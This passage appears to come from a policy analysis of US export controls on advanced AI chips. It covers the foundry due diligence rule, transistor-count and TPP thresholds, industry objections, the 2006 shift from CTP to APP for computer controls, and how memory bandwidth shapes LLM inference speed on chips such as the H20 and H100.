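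IFP's figure of two million dies suggests a much bigger leak than SemiAnalysis's account does. SemiAnalysis mentions thousands of wafers, which it calls a low volume compared with the tens of thousands that SMIC had run for Huawei in China. If each die measured 600 mm², a wafer would hold at most 118 of them, and two million dies would take at least 17,000 wafers. IFP also estimated that Huawei's stockpiles would be enough for about one million Ascend 910Cs.

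A test on finished chips came too late here, because the chip was finished only after Huawei had the dies. A better definition of performance density would not have helped either. The sales were illegal regardless of the dies' performance density, since Huawei was under sanctions and had used other buyers to hide its involvement. TSMC needed a way to verify customers' claims independently.

A foundry had little to judge a chip by except the 2023 warning sign, which was HBM combined with more than 50 billion transistors. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explained why this was not enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also reach the limits in 3A090, and a customer could order a die just below that number and hire a packaging company to build it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes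 prohibited the foundry from examining the design file, and even with the file it was hard to work out a chip's performance. BIS wanted a test based on facts that manufacturers could verify themselves, so it chose the process node and the number of transistors.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The resulting rule, known as the foundry due diligence rule, took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It applies to foundries and to OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies), which package and test chips for other firms.

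Under the rule, a foundry or packager exporting a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer node, or with non-planar transistors, must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. It then needs a licence to export the chip anywhere in the world. Because this presumption covers a wide range of products, including phone processors, the rule offers three ways to overcome it, which BIS (2025) labels a, b and c in a note to 3A090.a.

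| Route | Who vouches for the chip | What they have to state |
|---|---|---|
| a | A designer that BIS has approved or that counts as authorised | TPP and performance density, below the limits of 3A090.a |
| b | The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China | Transistor count of the final package, below the limit |
| c | A packager on BIS's approved list | Transistor count of the final package, below the limit |

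For companies that BIS trusts, the ordinary measures still apply, and a datasheet is enough. The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Alphabet. BIS won't approve a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, because it might be pressured to give foundries false information. A designer from Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries is authorised if it has agreed to give the foundry information about itself and its chips. The foundry vets the designer with a questionnaire and tells BIS every quarter which 3A090.a chips it made for the designer and how many.

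Authorised status was due to end on 13 April 2026 for designers that had not applied for approval, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. From then on, a designer keeps the status for only 180 days after applying.

Routes b and c serve everyone else, and here transistors replace TPP and density. The company adds up the approximate transistor count of every advanced logic die in the final package. BIS gives two ways to estimate the count for one die:

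approximate transistor count = transistor density of the node × die area

The transistor density is the number of transistors that the node can fit into a square millimetre. No real chip is packed that tightly throughout, so multiplying this density by the die's area gives too high a count, sometimes by a wide margin. Nvidia says the A100 has 54.2 billion transistors, but multiplying its area of 826 mm² by the node's density of about 90 million per square millimetre gives 74 billion. The error is harmless here because a die that passes with an inflated count would also pass with the true one. If a chip is close to the limit, the company may use the second method, running standard design software on the layout file to estimate how many transistors the die actually has.

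The basic limit is 30 billion transistors per package. For packages without HBM, BIS set higher limits of 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The rule doesn't mention 2028, so a literal reading returns the limit to 30 billion for that year, which BIS probably did not intend. Under another passage, companies must presume that a chip is controlled if its count is "below" 30 billion, while the explanation published with the rule uses "exceeding". In February 2025, BIS issued a correction under the same title, but it only fixed the table of licence requirements and reprinted both slips.

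At the basic limit, the first method allows 250 mm² of silicon on a node with 120 million transistors per square millimetre, or 333 mm² on one with 90 million. On a 16-nanometre node with 30 million, it allows 1,000 mm², which is larger than any die a lithography machine can print. The test is therefore strict for new nodes and has almost no effect on the oldest ones it covers.

*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two purposes of the rule, which are to get chips classified correctly and to give the US government direct oversight of designers and packagers. The transistor count serves only the first purpose. BIS expected about 375 more licence applications a year, which is few for such a broad presumption. It assumed that most orders would overcome the presumption by one of the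 three routes.

### How well does the count sort chips?

Judging by Nvidia's figures, a package below the transistor limit could still be an advanced AI chip, which BIS considered very unlikely. Half an A100 would have only 27.1 billion transistors, so a count from the layout file would put it below the limit, but it would still fall under paragraph a.2.

Newer designs get more performance from each transistor. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, or about 198 per billion transistors. A smaller chip with the same ratio would reach a TPP of 1,600 with about 8 billion transistors and 4,800 with about 24 billion. With 30 billion, its TPP would be about 5,900, well above the highest limit in 3A090.

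Such a chip still needs a licence for China. An attestation under route b or c removes the presumption, but a chip that reaches the TPP and density thresholds remains controlled. Below 30 billion transistors, the foundry's proof relies more on the customer's description of the design, which BIS had concluded it could not trust.

Lowering the limit would catch more of these chips, along with many that have nothing to do with AI data centres. By Huawei's figures, the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor has about 29 billion transistors (238 million per square millimetre on a footprint of 121 mm²), slightly more than half as many as an A100. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor from 2021, has 57 billion, more than an A100, but its TPP is far below 1,600. A transistor count depends on how big and how finely made a chip is, and a large processor for laptops, servers or network equipment can match an AI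 chip on both.

Apple can avoid the problem because it is an approved designer and uses route a, but a start-up with an equally harmless chip may not have that option. Over-inclusion therefore mostly burdens small or new designers and the foundries and packagers that serve them.

### What changed in November 2026

Another weakness of the count was that even a designer based in China could use routes b and c of the 2025 rule if its chip stayed under the limit and a trusted company packaged it. Those routes depended on who packaged the chip and, for route b, where they packaged it, but not on where the designer was based.

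BIS closed this opening in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which also restricts remote access to AI chips. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the amendment gives designers in places that need a licence for advanced AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption, and gives the US government more oversight when companies from those places have chips made elsewhere. Morrison Foerster add that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and that whether it applies depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

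*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the most detailed account, from the Korean trade press, reports that routes b and c are now closed to designers located or headquartered in the country groups that BIS treats as a concern, which include China and Russia. Both routes are also closed to designers in five countries that BIS added because of the risk of diversion: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. All these designers can now use only route a. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in South-East Asia, splitting an AI chip into dies below the transistor limit and ordering them from a foundry in Korea or Taiwan.

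The transistor count no longer matters for these designers. A chip with 5 billion transistors and one with 29 billion are subject to the same presumption if they come from an unapproved company in Singapore. BIS has replaced a technical test with a judgement about the company, at least where it thinks the risk is highest. This closes the gap for small, efficient dies in those countries, but it also catches every unapproved designer there, whatever they make.

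이 expects the change to hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers. Small designers without approved status were the main users of the two routes, and six of the 24 packagers on BIS's list are Korean. A front company can still move to a country where routes b and c remain open, so BIS may have to keep adding countries.

No version of the foundry rule can do much about dies that China makes for itself, because it works only through foundries that obey it. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) consider it almost certain that Chinese factories can supply Huawei with millions of advanced dies for AI chips in 2026, using the several hundred deep-ultraviolet lithography machines they already have. For domestic production, Fedasiuk and Torres recommend controls on the machines and their servicing.

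### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for more than 99% of US chip industry revenue, sent BIS objections to the 2025 rule. SIA (2025) accepted that some controls were necessary and focused on cases where it thought the presumption served no purpose.

SIA's broadest request was to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they are far below the limit and unlikely to be used for training AI. This argument is doubtful for the newest designs. With the H100's performance per transistor, a chip of 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 1,980 and take up about 100 mm², so a.2 would cover it. A customer could also join several such dies in one package. SIA anticipated part of this and offered a narrower exemption that would exclude chips with HBM or an equivalent capability, such as direct links between dies.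 This would address most of the packaging risk, but a foundry would have to recognise such links in a customer's design.

SIA's case is stronger for prototypes. Foundries make many of them on shared wafers, where several customers split the cost and each gets a few hundred dies. Every such order can trigger the presumption. SIA proposed exempting these wafers, or at least allowing each end user up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run. At 600 dies a run, a buyer would need more than 3,300 runs to collect the two million dies that Huawei obtained. BIS would lose very little by granting this request, and it could watch for repeated orders. SIA also asked to exempt test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process and gets back after packaging.

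Another complaint about route c is that the foundry needs the packager's attestation before it ships the wafer, when the final package doesn't yet exist. The packager can only attest to a plan, using technical details that it may have to get from the foundry. SIA wanted BIS to drop the requirement when a foundry ships to an approved packager. BIS involved packagers because they see the finished product, so it would make sense to have them attest when they ship it, and to require only a declared design before that. Shipping without any attestation would be riskier, since the foundry could no longer say what its dies were for.

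SIA also asked BIS not to count dummy transistors. Foundries add these non-working transistors to keep the pattern on the die even, which helps later production steps and reduces defects, but they contribute nothing to performance. The rule's method for close cases counts "both active and passive" transistors, which may or may not include dummy transistors. Excluding them would be fairer, but the foundry would have to identify them in the layout file, which some contracts don't allow it to inspect. Dummy transistors don't affect the simpler method, because its estimate depends only on the node and the area.

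### Performance per transistor

If BIS can count transistors, it could also change the density formula to divide TPP by the number of transistors instead of by area. BIS's rules do not combine the two numbers this way. With this measure, blank silicon and loose layouts would no longer help a designer lower a chip's measured density. BIS would also no longer have to choose between counting a stack by its footprint and counting it by its layers.

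Nvidia publishes transistor counts for its data-centre GPUs, so it is easy to see how they would score.

| Chip | TPP | Transistors (billions) | TPP per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 21.1 | 95 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 54.2 | 92 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 | 198 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 80, if the same as the H100 | about 30 |

The V100 scores slightly higher than the A100 on performance per transistor. The A100's performance density is about two and a half times the V100's, but almost all of that gain came from fitting more transistors into the same area, and dividing by transistors cancels it out. CSET describes performance density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, and the process node is a large part of what makes a chip advanced. Any limit on performance per transistor low enough to catch the A100 would also catch the V100, an older chip that BIS did not want to restrict.

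The H20 gets the lowest score of the four, although it is one of the two newest. Its disabled cores still add to its transistor count, so slowing a chip down lowers this score as effectively as it lowers density. Adding cache would lower this score more than it lowers density, because cache cells are packed more tightly than most logic and so make up a larger share of a chip's transistors than of its area. Standard cache uses six transistors per bit, or 4.8 billion for 100 megabytes. Adding that much to the A100 would lower its score by 8% and probably make it better at AI work.

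Checking the ratio would be harder than checking the transistor count. A foundry knows a chip's node and area for certain, and can multiply the area by the node's transistor density to get an estimate that is never too low. That estimate is useful for enforcing a ceiling on transistors, but the ratio divides by the transistor count, so an overestimate makes the chip look less advanced than it is. The A100 would score 67 with the simple estimate of 74 billion transistors and 92 with Nvidia's figure. BIS would therefore have to require the slower counting method for every chip, and foundries would need the right to examine every layout file.

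Even then, the foundry would know only one of the ratio's two terms. To calculate the other, performance, it would have to ask the designer about the planned clock speed, how many cores will be switched on and how many operations each one performs. BIS turned to transistor counts for unfamiliar customers because it did not trust their answers to these questions.

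## What if only total performance per chip counted?

The simplest change would be to drop the density test and control data-centre chips by TPP alone, though choosing the limit would be hard. An exporter would then need only a datasheet. Density is harder to establish because a company that didn't design the chip may not know its die area. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) tells exporters who lack this figure to authorise the bureau to ask the designer for it. Without the density test, designers would also gain nothing from idle silicon or oversized dies, and the bureau would no longer have to decide whether a cache die is logic or memory.

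### A high limit or a low one

Suppose BIS kept only the limit of 4,800. A company could then sell data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,799 on dies as small as its technology allowed, and four of them would have a higher combined TPP than one H100. With a limit of 1,600, a buyer would need ten chips with a TPP of 1,599 to exceed one H100. Many AI servers hold eight H100s. Matching the TPP of such a server would take 27 chips under the higher limit or 80 under the lower one. These are minimums, because chips that share a job lose time passing data to each other.

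The present rule already leaves the ten-chip route open because it has no density test below a TPP of 1,600. The TPP limit matters most for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives scores for several Nvidia chips in or near that range. The table adds the V100 and Google's TPUv4, and its last two columns assume that BIS treats gaming and data-centre chips alike.

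| Chip | TPP | Performance density | 2023 rule | Limit of 4,800 alone | Limit of 1,600 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Free | Free | Free |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Free | Free | Controlled |
| L4 | 1,936 | 6.6 | Controlled (a.2) | Free | Controlled |
| RTX 4070 Ti (gaming) | 1,936 | Not relevant | Free | Free | Controlled |
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | Free | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Free | Free | Controlled |
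| TPUv4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | Controlled (a.2) | Free | Controlled |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,280 | Not relevant | Controlled (a.1), notification possible | Controlled | Controlled |

The high limit would leave the L4 and the TPUv4 uncontrolled. BIS might not mind omitting the L4, since a buyer would need nine of them to match an H100. The TPUv4 is a more serious omission because it has 88% of the A100's TPP.

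Besides older and gaming chips, the low limit would cover the L20 and the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rule. The L20's density is only 2% below the 3.2 threshold. If a TPP of 1,600 had been the only limit, Nvidia's best chip for China could have had a TPP of at most 1,599, about a third less than the H20's. That is a fairly small reduction for a limit that also covers mid-range gaming cards, unless BIS can exempt those cards in some other way.

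### Gaming chips and the marketing test

TPP can't separate gaming chips from data-centre chips, because the fastest gaming cards now score as high as older AI chips. The RTX 4090 performs 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 660 × 8 = 5,280. That is 6% more than the A100's, and three RTX 4090s match one H100 on paper.

The 2023 rule therefore also takes a chip's purpose into account, and exempts chips below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that this exemption should keep the controls from spreading to more and more non-data-centre chips. The RTX 4090 is above 4,800, so its exporter has to use the notification procedure instead.

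Notification works poorly for gaming cards. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, each notification may name only one end user, and a distributor can't be a party to it, but a company that sells through shops doesn't know its customers in advance. Tom's Hardware concluded that Nvidia could no longer ship the RTX 4090 to China at all. Nvidia then made the RTX 4090D, which had to be only about 9% slower to bring its total performance below 4,800. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* reported that Nvidia could keep selling it there.

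Below a TPP of 4,800, a chip's purpose can decide whether it needs a licence. Tom's Hardware lists the same TPP for the L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, but only the L4 needs a licence for China. A company can't avoid the rule just by relabelling a chip, because BIS also looks at its technical features. In Tom's Hardware's reading, an RTX 4070 Ti with a server-style cooler would count as a data-centre card, but a buyer can replace a cooler after the sale.

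Some of the other differences are in software. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Nvidia's drivers prevent gaming cards from exchanging data directly, which its main data-centre GPUs can do. In June 2024, the start-up Tiny Corp. released modified drivers that removed this restriction from the RTX 4090. The paper also cites reports that Chinese users run AI workloads on RTX 3090s and 4090s.

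*Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), which experts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) submitted to BIS in a personal capacity, calls telling the two kinds of chip apart a partly intractable problem. At the time, training a leading general-purpose model took thousands to tens of thousands of export-controlled chips, while a leading specialised model, such as one that predicts protein sequences or writes code, took only tens to hundreds. Developers could also train specialised models on gaming GPUs at a reasonable cost. The marketing test is therefore more useful against very large projects, for which gaming cards are a poor substitute, than against small projects with military uses.

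### What the industry asked for

BIS knew that its parameters were rough. When it published the 2023 rule, it asked for comments on how to limit 3A090 to chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems, and on how to define chips that are not for data centres.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) objected that exporters can't use the notification procedure for data-centre chips with a TPP below 4,800 and a density of 5.92 or more, such as the L4, because these chips fall under a.2. The association pointed out that BIS exempts non-data-centre chips below 4,800 entirely, and took this as an official judgement that chips below that level are less powerful. It saw no "national-security-based or other logical reason" why a high density should rule out notification. It asked BIS only to stop using density to choose between notification and a licence for chips below 4,800, not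 to abolish the density test.

BIS's worry that buyers could order many small chips answers part of this argument, because it applies however weak each chip is. The exemption for gaming chips doesn't show that BIS considers every chip below 4,800 harmless. It covers only chips not meant for data centres, which is where a buyer would combine them.

The association's remedy is more convincing than its argument, because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the quantity and the end user as well as the chip when it reviews a notification. It could let a hospital buy 50 L4s but stop an AI developer from buying 50,000, which would be impossible with a limit on the chip alone.

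But this safeguard works only if BIS sees the orders in time. The Semiconductor Industry Association also asked for bulk authorisations and for exporters to report shipments afterwards instead of notifying BIS beforehand. If BIS granted all these requests, a buyer could collect thousands of small, dense chips before the agency noticed. BIS could reasonably extend notification to these chips, but should then keep the advance review.

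The association also proposed a mass-market exclusion, modelled on an existing one for software. It would exempt chips that retailers sell from stock to anyone, in shops or online, and that users can install without much help from the supplier. The association argued that the way these chips are sold makes effective control impossible. It has a point, since no agency can track every graphics card that leaves a shop. But the proposal has no performance ceiling, so it would exempt the RTX 4090 and any faster successor, even one that outperformed today's data-centre chips. If a ceiling were added, BIS would again have to choose a TPP limit for gaming cards.

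The association suggested clarifying the marketing test by defining a data centre as a facility that provides shared access to applications and data through complex computing, storage and network infrastructure. This definition describes a building, but an exporter has to classify a chip, and many chips work equally well in a data centre or a desktop computer. The association also recommended that BIS work out more precise technical parameters with its industry advisory committees.

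### What a TPP figure leaves out

Even among chips that clearly belong in data centres, equal TPP doesn't mean equal usefulness, partly because TPP uses peak speeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's published figures assume the boost clock, which a GPU can sustain only for a limited time before power use and temperature force it to slow down. They used peak figures in their study to compare GPUs from almost two decades consistently, since no benchmark covers that whole period. Regulators benefit from the same consistency, but a chip that runs close to its peak can have the same score as one that rarely does.

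It is also easy to take the wrong figure from a datasheet. Tom's Hardware gave the H100 a TPP of 7,912, half the correct value. It mistook the chip's 16-bit speed for dense matrices, 989 trillion operations per second, for the sparse speed and divided it by two. The mistake doesn't affect the H100's legal status, since 7,912 is still far above 4,800. On the H20, the same mistake would turn a TPP of 2,368 into 1,184, below the lowest threshold in the rule.

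The third difficulty is that a chip's TPP can depend on the length of the numbers it processes. The A100 performs 156 trillion operations per second at 32 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is 4,992 either way. But Del Sozzo and colleagues list Nvidia's B300 at 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, about three times as many rather than twice as many. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits, and the rule uses the higher value. By that measure the B300 is 3.5 times as powerful as the H100, but for a buyer who works with 8-bit numbers it is only 2.3 times as powerful.

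TPP can also understate a chip's usefulness because it counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. If a model works nearly as well with 4-bit numbers, a chip that reaches a given TPP at 4 bits is far more useful than one that reaches it only at 16 bits. Developers have moved towards shorter numbers. Gupta and colleagues cite a test in which converting Meta's Llama-3-8B model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers changed a standard measure of its predictions by only about 0.02%.

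Gupta and colleagues see this as part of a broader problem. As software becomes more efficient, developers can do more with the same hardware, so any hardware limit becomes less effective, whether it applies to density or TPP. But developers with unrestricted chips can use the same software, so the controls may still preserve their lead even if they can't stop others from reaching a given capability.

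Counting bits has some theoretical support. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) proposes measuring computing by how much information passes from an operation's inputs to its outputs. If all input values are equally likely, this comes close to TPP's method of scaling by the length of the inputs. The approach also supports using dense speeds, since a value already known to be zero carries no information. But the amount of information a chip processes doesn't show how much that information is worth to an AI developer.

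Small changes in the definition can have large effects. According to Hawkins and Vuduc, the 2022 rule used the bit length of the longest input or output, while the 2023 revision counts only inputs. The two methods give different scores when a chip multiplies short numbers and stores the results in longer ones, as chips often do. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit inputs with 32-bit results would score 19,200 under the 2022 rule and 4,800 under the revision.

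### How quickly a fixed limit dates

A TPP limit also means something different each year, because chips get faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues, a team at MIT, measured the pace with data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the first ones in the mid-2000s to the B300 in 2025. They took peak speeds and other specifications mainly from Nvidia's documents and fitted an exponential curve to each:

value = α × e^(βt)

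Here t is the year, and α and β are constants chosen to fit the data. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. The study uses dense speeds, and it uses the speeds of Nvidia's matrix units from the time Nvidia introduced them.

| Specification | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 1.43 |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 1.67 |
| 64-bit speed | 20.1% to 40.1% | 3.79 to 2.05 |
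| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 |
| Release price | 14.8% | 5.03 |

The range for 64-bit speed reflects two groups of GPUs, those with few 64-bit units and those with many. If the sample contains only the fastest GPU of each year, 16-bit speed doubles every 1.32 years.

Growth is slower in other samples. Epoch AI, a research group, found that 16-bit speed rose by 36% a year across 170 devices, doubling about every 2.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues say the results differ because Epoch AI covered a wider range of devices and analysed matrix units separately from ordinary ones. Their own sample is the better guide for export controls, since Nvidia sells more than 90% of data-centre GPUs.

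The 4,800 limit is 96% of the TPP of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, but only 9% of that of the B300, released five years later. A fixed TPP limit therefore gets stricter relative to the best chips and begins to cover products that nobody had in mind when BIS set it, and much the same happens with density limits. If gaming cards improved as fast as data-centre GPUs, a card with the RTX 4070 Ti's price and position in the range would exceed a TPP of 4,800 in about two years.

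Del Sozzo and colleagues also estimated how far the controls hold back foreign buyers. Under the 2025 rule, the fastest chip Nvidia could export to restricted countries without a licence was the H20, and the B300's TPP was 23.6 times as high. In December 2025, the US government agreed to let approved customers buy the H200, in return for 25% of sales revenue. The ratio then fell to 3.54, the same as under the original 2022 rule. At the study's growth rate for 16-bit speed, the first gap equals about six and a half years of progress and the second about two and a half.

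Both ratios depend on the B300's 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the B300 is 15 times as powerful as the H20 and 2.3 times as powerful as the H200. The gap in TPP per dollar started smaller and fell from 5.16 to 2.57. The estimates also assume that buyers can't get comparable chips elsewhere, but the study describes the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C. However, Chinese companies could make far fewer chips than Nvidia.

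The gap narrowed because the government changed its licensing policy, while the definition of TPP and the thresholds in 3A090 stayed the same. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) turned the new policy into a numerical test. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth can now receive case-by-case review. A limit in the control list determines only which sales the government examines, so the amount of computing power that reaches buyers depends on which licences it grants.

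### The precedent of computer controls

The United States has already had to replace one performance formula that technology overtook. From the early 1990s until 2006, it controlled exports of powerful computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The exporter rated each processor in the computer, with an adjustment for the length of the numbers it handled, and then added up the ratings:

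CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP₁ is the rating of the fastest processor. The others count for less, because processors lose some speed when they work together. Their coefficient C is 0.75 if they share memory. Without shared memory, it falls from 0.75 for the first few dozen processors to 0.30 for those after the 256th, and slow connections reduce it further. A computer with 100 identical processors, fast connections and no shared memory counts as about 60 processors.

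Officials had to keep raising the limits. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (March 2000) let companies export computers of up to 33,000 MTOPS to a middle group of countries without a licence. The bureau raised that figure to 45,000 that October. After it became the Bureau of Industry and Security, its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced an increase in the general control level from 28,000 to 190,000.

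Higher limits did not solve the main problem, which was that buyers could link cheap, ordinary processors into clusters. By 2006, Chinese clusters were on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP did not distinguish these clusters well enough from vector supercomputers, special-order machines whose processors work on long rows of numbers at once. The government considered vector machines much more important for national security. CTP also gave credit for operations on short numbers. Ordinary processors had gained these operations to handle sound and video, and counting them could make a machine look twice as capable at scientific computing as it was.

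BIS replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), in weighted teraflops:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of floating-point operations per second, counting only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. These weights roughly correct for the share of peak speed that each kind achieved on real work. The new limit was 0.75, which a computer with non-vector processors reaches at 2.5 trillion operations per second and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. BIS had also considered counting processors or adding memory and interconnect bandwidth to the formula, but rejected these ideas because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

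The new formula left out clusters of processors joined by ordinary computer networks. China could already build these, so BIS largely gave up on controlling them and concentrated on machines it could still control. In 2023, BIS faced a similar problem with small AI chips, but it added the density test to keep them under control. A TPP limit of 4,800 alone would be closer to the 2006 approach. It would also give up more control, because ordinary processors were widely available in 2006, while Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips.

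Unlike TPP, APP also ignores arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. It was meant for scientific simulations, which needed 64-bit arithmetic, whereas TPP is meant for AI, which uses shorter numbers. The H20 performs about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which would give it an APP of 0.3 as a non-vector processor, less than half the 2006 limit. TPP could become as misleading as APP is for AI chips if AI developers came to depend on a kind of computing that TPP doesn't count.

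A new formula can also loosen controls in ways that are hard to see from outside. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reviewed the change and found that officials had not documented why they chose 0.75 over other possible limits. The Departments of Commerce and Defense disagreed, saying that they had compared data from many sources and discussed the limit with foreign governments. GAO also identified 29 computers that the government had licensed under strict conditions since 2002, 28 of which would no longer need a licence. If BIS replaced the density test with a TPP limit, it could avoid this criticism by publishing a list of the chips whose status would change.

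## Would memory and interconnect bandwidth be better measures?

TPP and performance density count only arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch data from memory and, in a large system, exchange results with other chips. Memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth measure how much data per second it can move in each of these ways. BIS used an interconnect limit in 2022 and dropped it a year later. In January 2026 it adopted a memory bandwidth limit, which it uses to help decide how to treat licence applications for China.

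### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a trained model, called inference, has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Prefill and decode strain different parts of the chip. A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, which the chip has to fetch from memory. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, so it can use each parameter many times per fetch, and the arithmetic units are the bottleneck. Memory is the bottleneck in decode because the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token. *HyPAIC* (2026), a design study for a personal AI computer, also points to the KV cache, which stores intermediate results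 for earlier tokens. The cache saves the chip from repeating calculations, so decode involves even less arithmetic for each byte read.

Engineers find the bottleneck by comparing a task with the chip's balance point:

balance point = peak operations per second ÷ memory bandwidth in bytes per second

A task is limited by memory bandwidth if it needs fewer operations per byte than the chip's balance point, and by arithmetic if it needs more. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) puts the balance point of Nvidia's H200 at about 206 operations per byte. Decode for a single user needs only one or two, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), so about 99% of the H200's arithmetic capacity goes unused. *The Illusion of Power Capping* also finds that a lower clock speed slows the matrix work in prefill, but in decode that work is limited by memory at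 any clock speed. Lowering the clock speed also lowers TPP, so a company can cut a chip's TPP considerably without slowing decode.

Extra memory bandwidth does little for prefill once the chip has enough. In simulations from *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023), raising bandwidth from 800 to 2,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s) shortened prefill by 14.3%. A further increase to 3,200 GB/s brought only a 3.5% improvement.

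### An example with an H20 and an H100

Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each. The parameters take up 60 GB, which fits in the memory of one H100 (80 GB) or one H20 (96 GB). Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. This gives two simple estimates:

time to read the prompt = 2 × parameters × tokens in the prompt ÷ operations per second

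time to write one token = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth

Processing a 2,000-token prompt takes 2 × 30 billion × 2,000 = 120 trillion operations. To generate each token of the answer, the chip must read 60 GB from memory.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Time to read 2,000 tokens | 0.12 seconds | 0.81 seconds |
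| Time to write one token | 0.0179 seconds | 0.0150 seconds |

The H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H100 to process the prompt but generates tokens 19% faster, so it finishes first when the answer is longer than about 240 tokens. For a 500-token answer, the H20 takes 8.3 seconds in total and the H100 takes 9.1, even though the H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP.

The example assumes that both chips run at their published peak speeds and serve one user at a time, and that the model uses all its parameters for every token, though many recent models use only a fraction of them. It leaves out the KV cache, which would add a few gigabytes at most for a prompt of this length, and the arithmetic that relates the prompt's tokens to one another.

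The most doubtful of these assumptions is that chips run at peak speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed decode for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared the results with the speeds implied by published bandwidth. An H100 reached only 19% to 31% of the implied speed, while the L4, a much smaller chip, reached 35% to 81%. For one model, the H100 reached 27% and the L4 81%, so the H100's measured advantage was a third of what published bandwidth implied. The gap is probably smaller for a 30-billion-parameter model, because fixed delays matter less when each token takes longer. But bandwidth, like TPP, is a theoretical maximum, and it can overstate the advantage of the fastest chips.

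### Many users at once

Data centres usually group users' requests into batches, so that the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for every user in the batch. With 16-bit parameters, the number of operations per byte is roughly the number of tokens that the chip processes together. The balance point is 295 operations per byte for the H100 and 37 for the H20, so arithmetic starts to limit the H20 at a much smaller batch size. In the example, the H100 generates text faster once a batch holds more than about 44 users. *SPAD* (2025) reports a similar result for its simulated memory-heavy chips, which fall behind an H100 at a batch of 256.

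Long conversations reduce this effect. Users can share the parameters, but the chip has to read each user's KV cache separately. The H20 therefore keeps its advantage for longer when serving a few users with long documents than when serving many with short questions.

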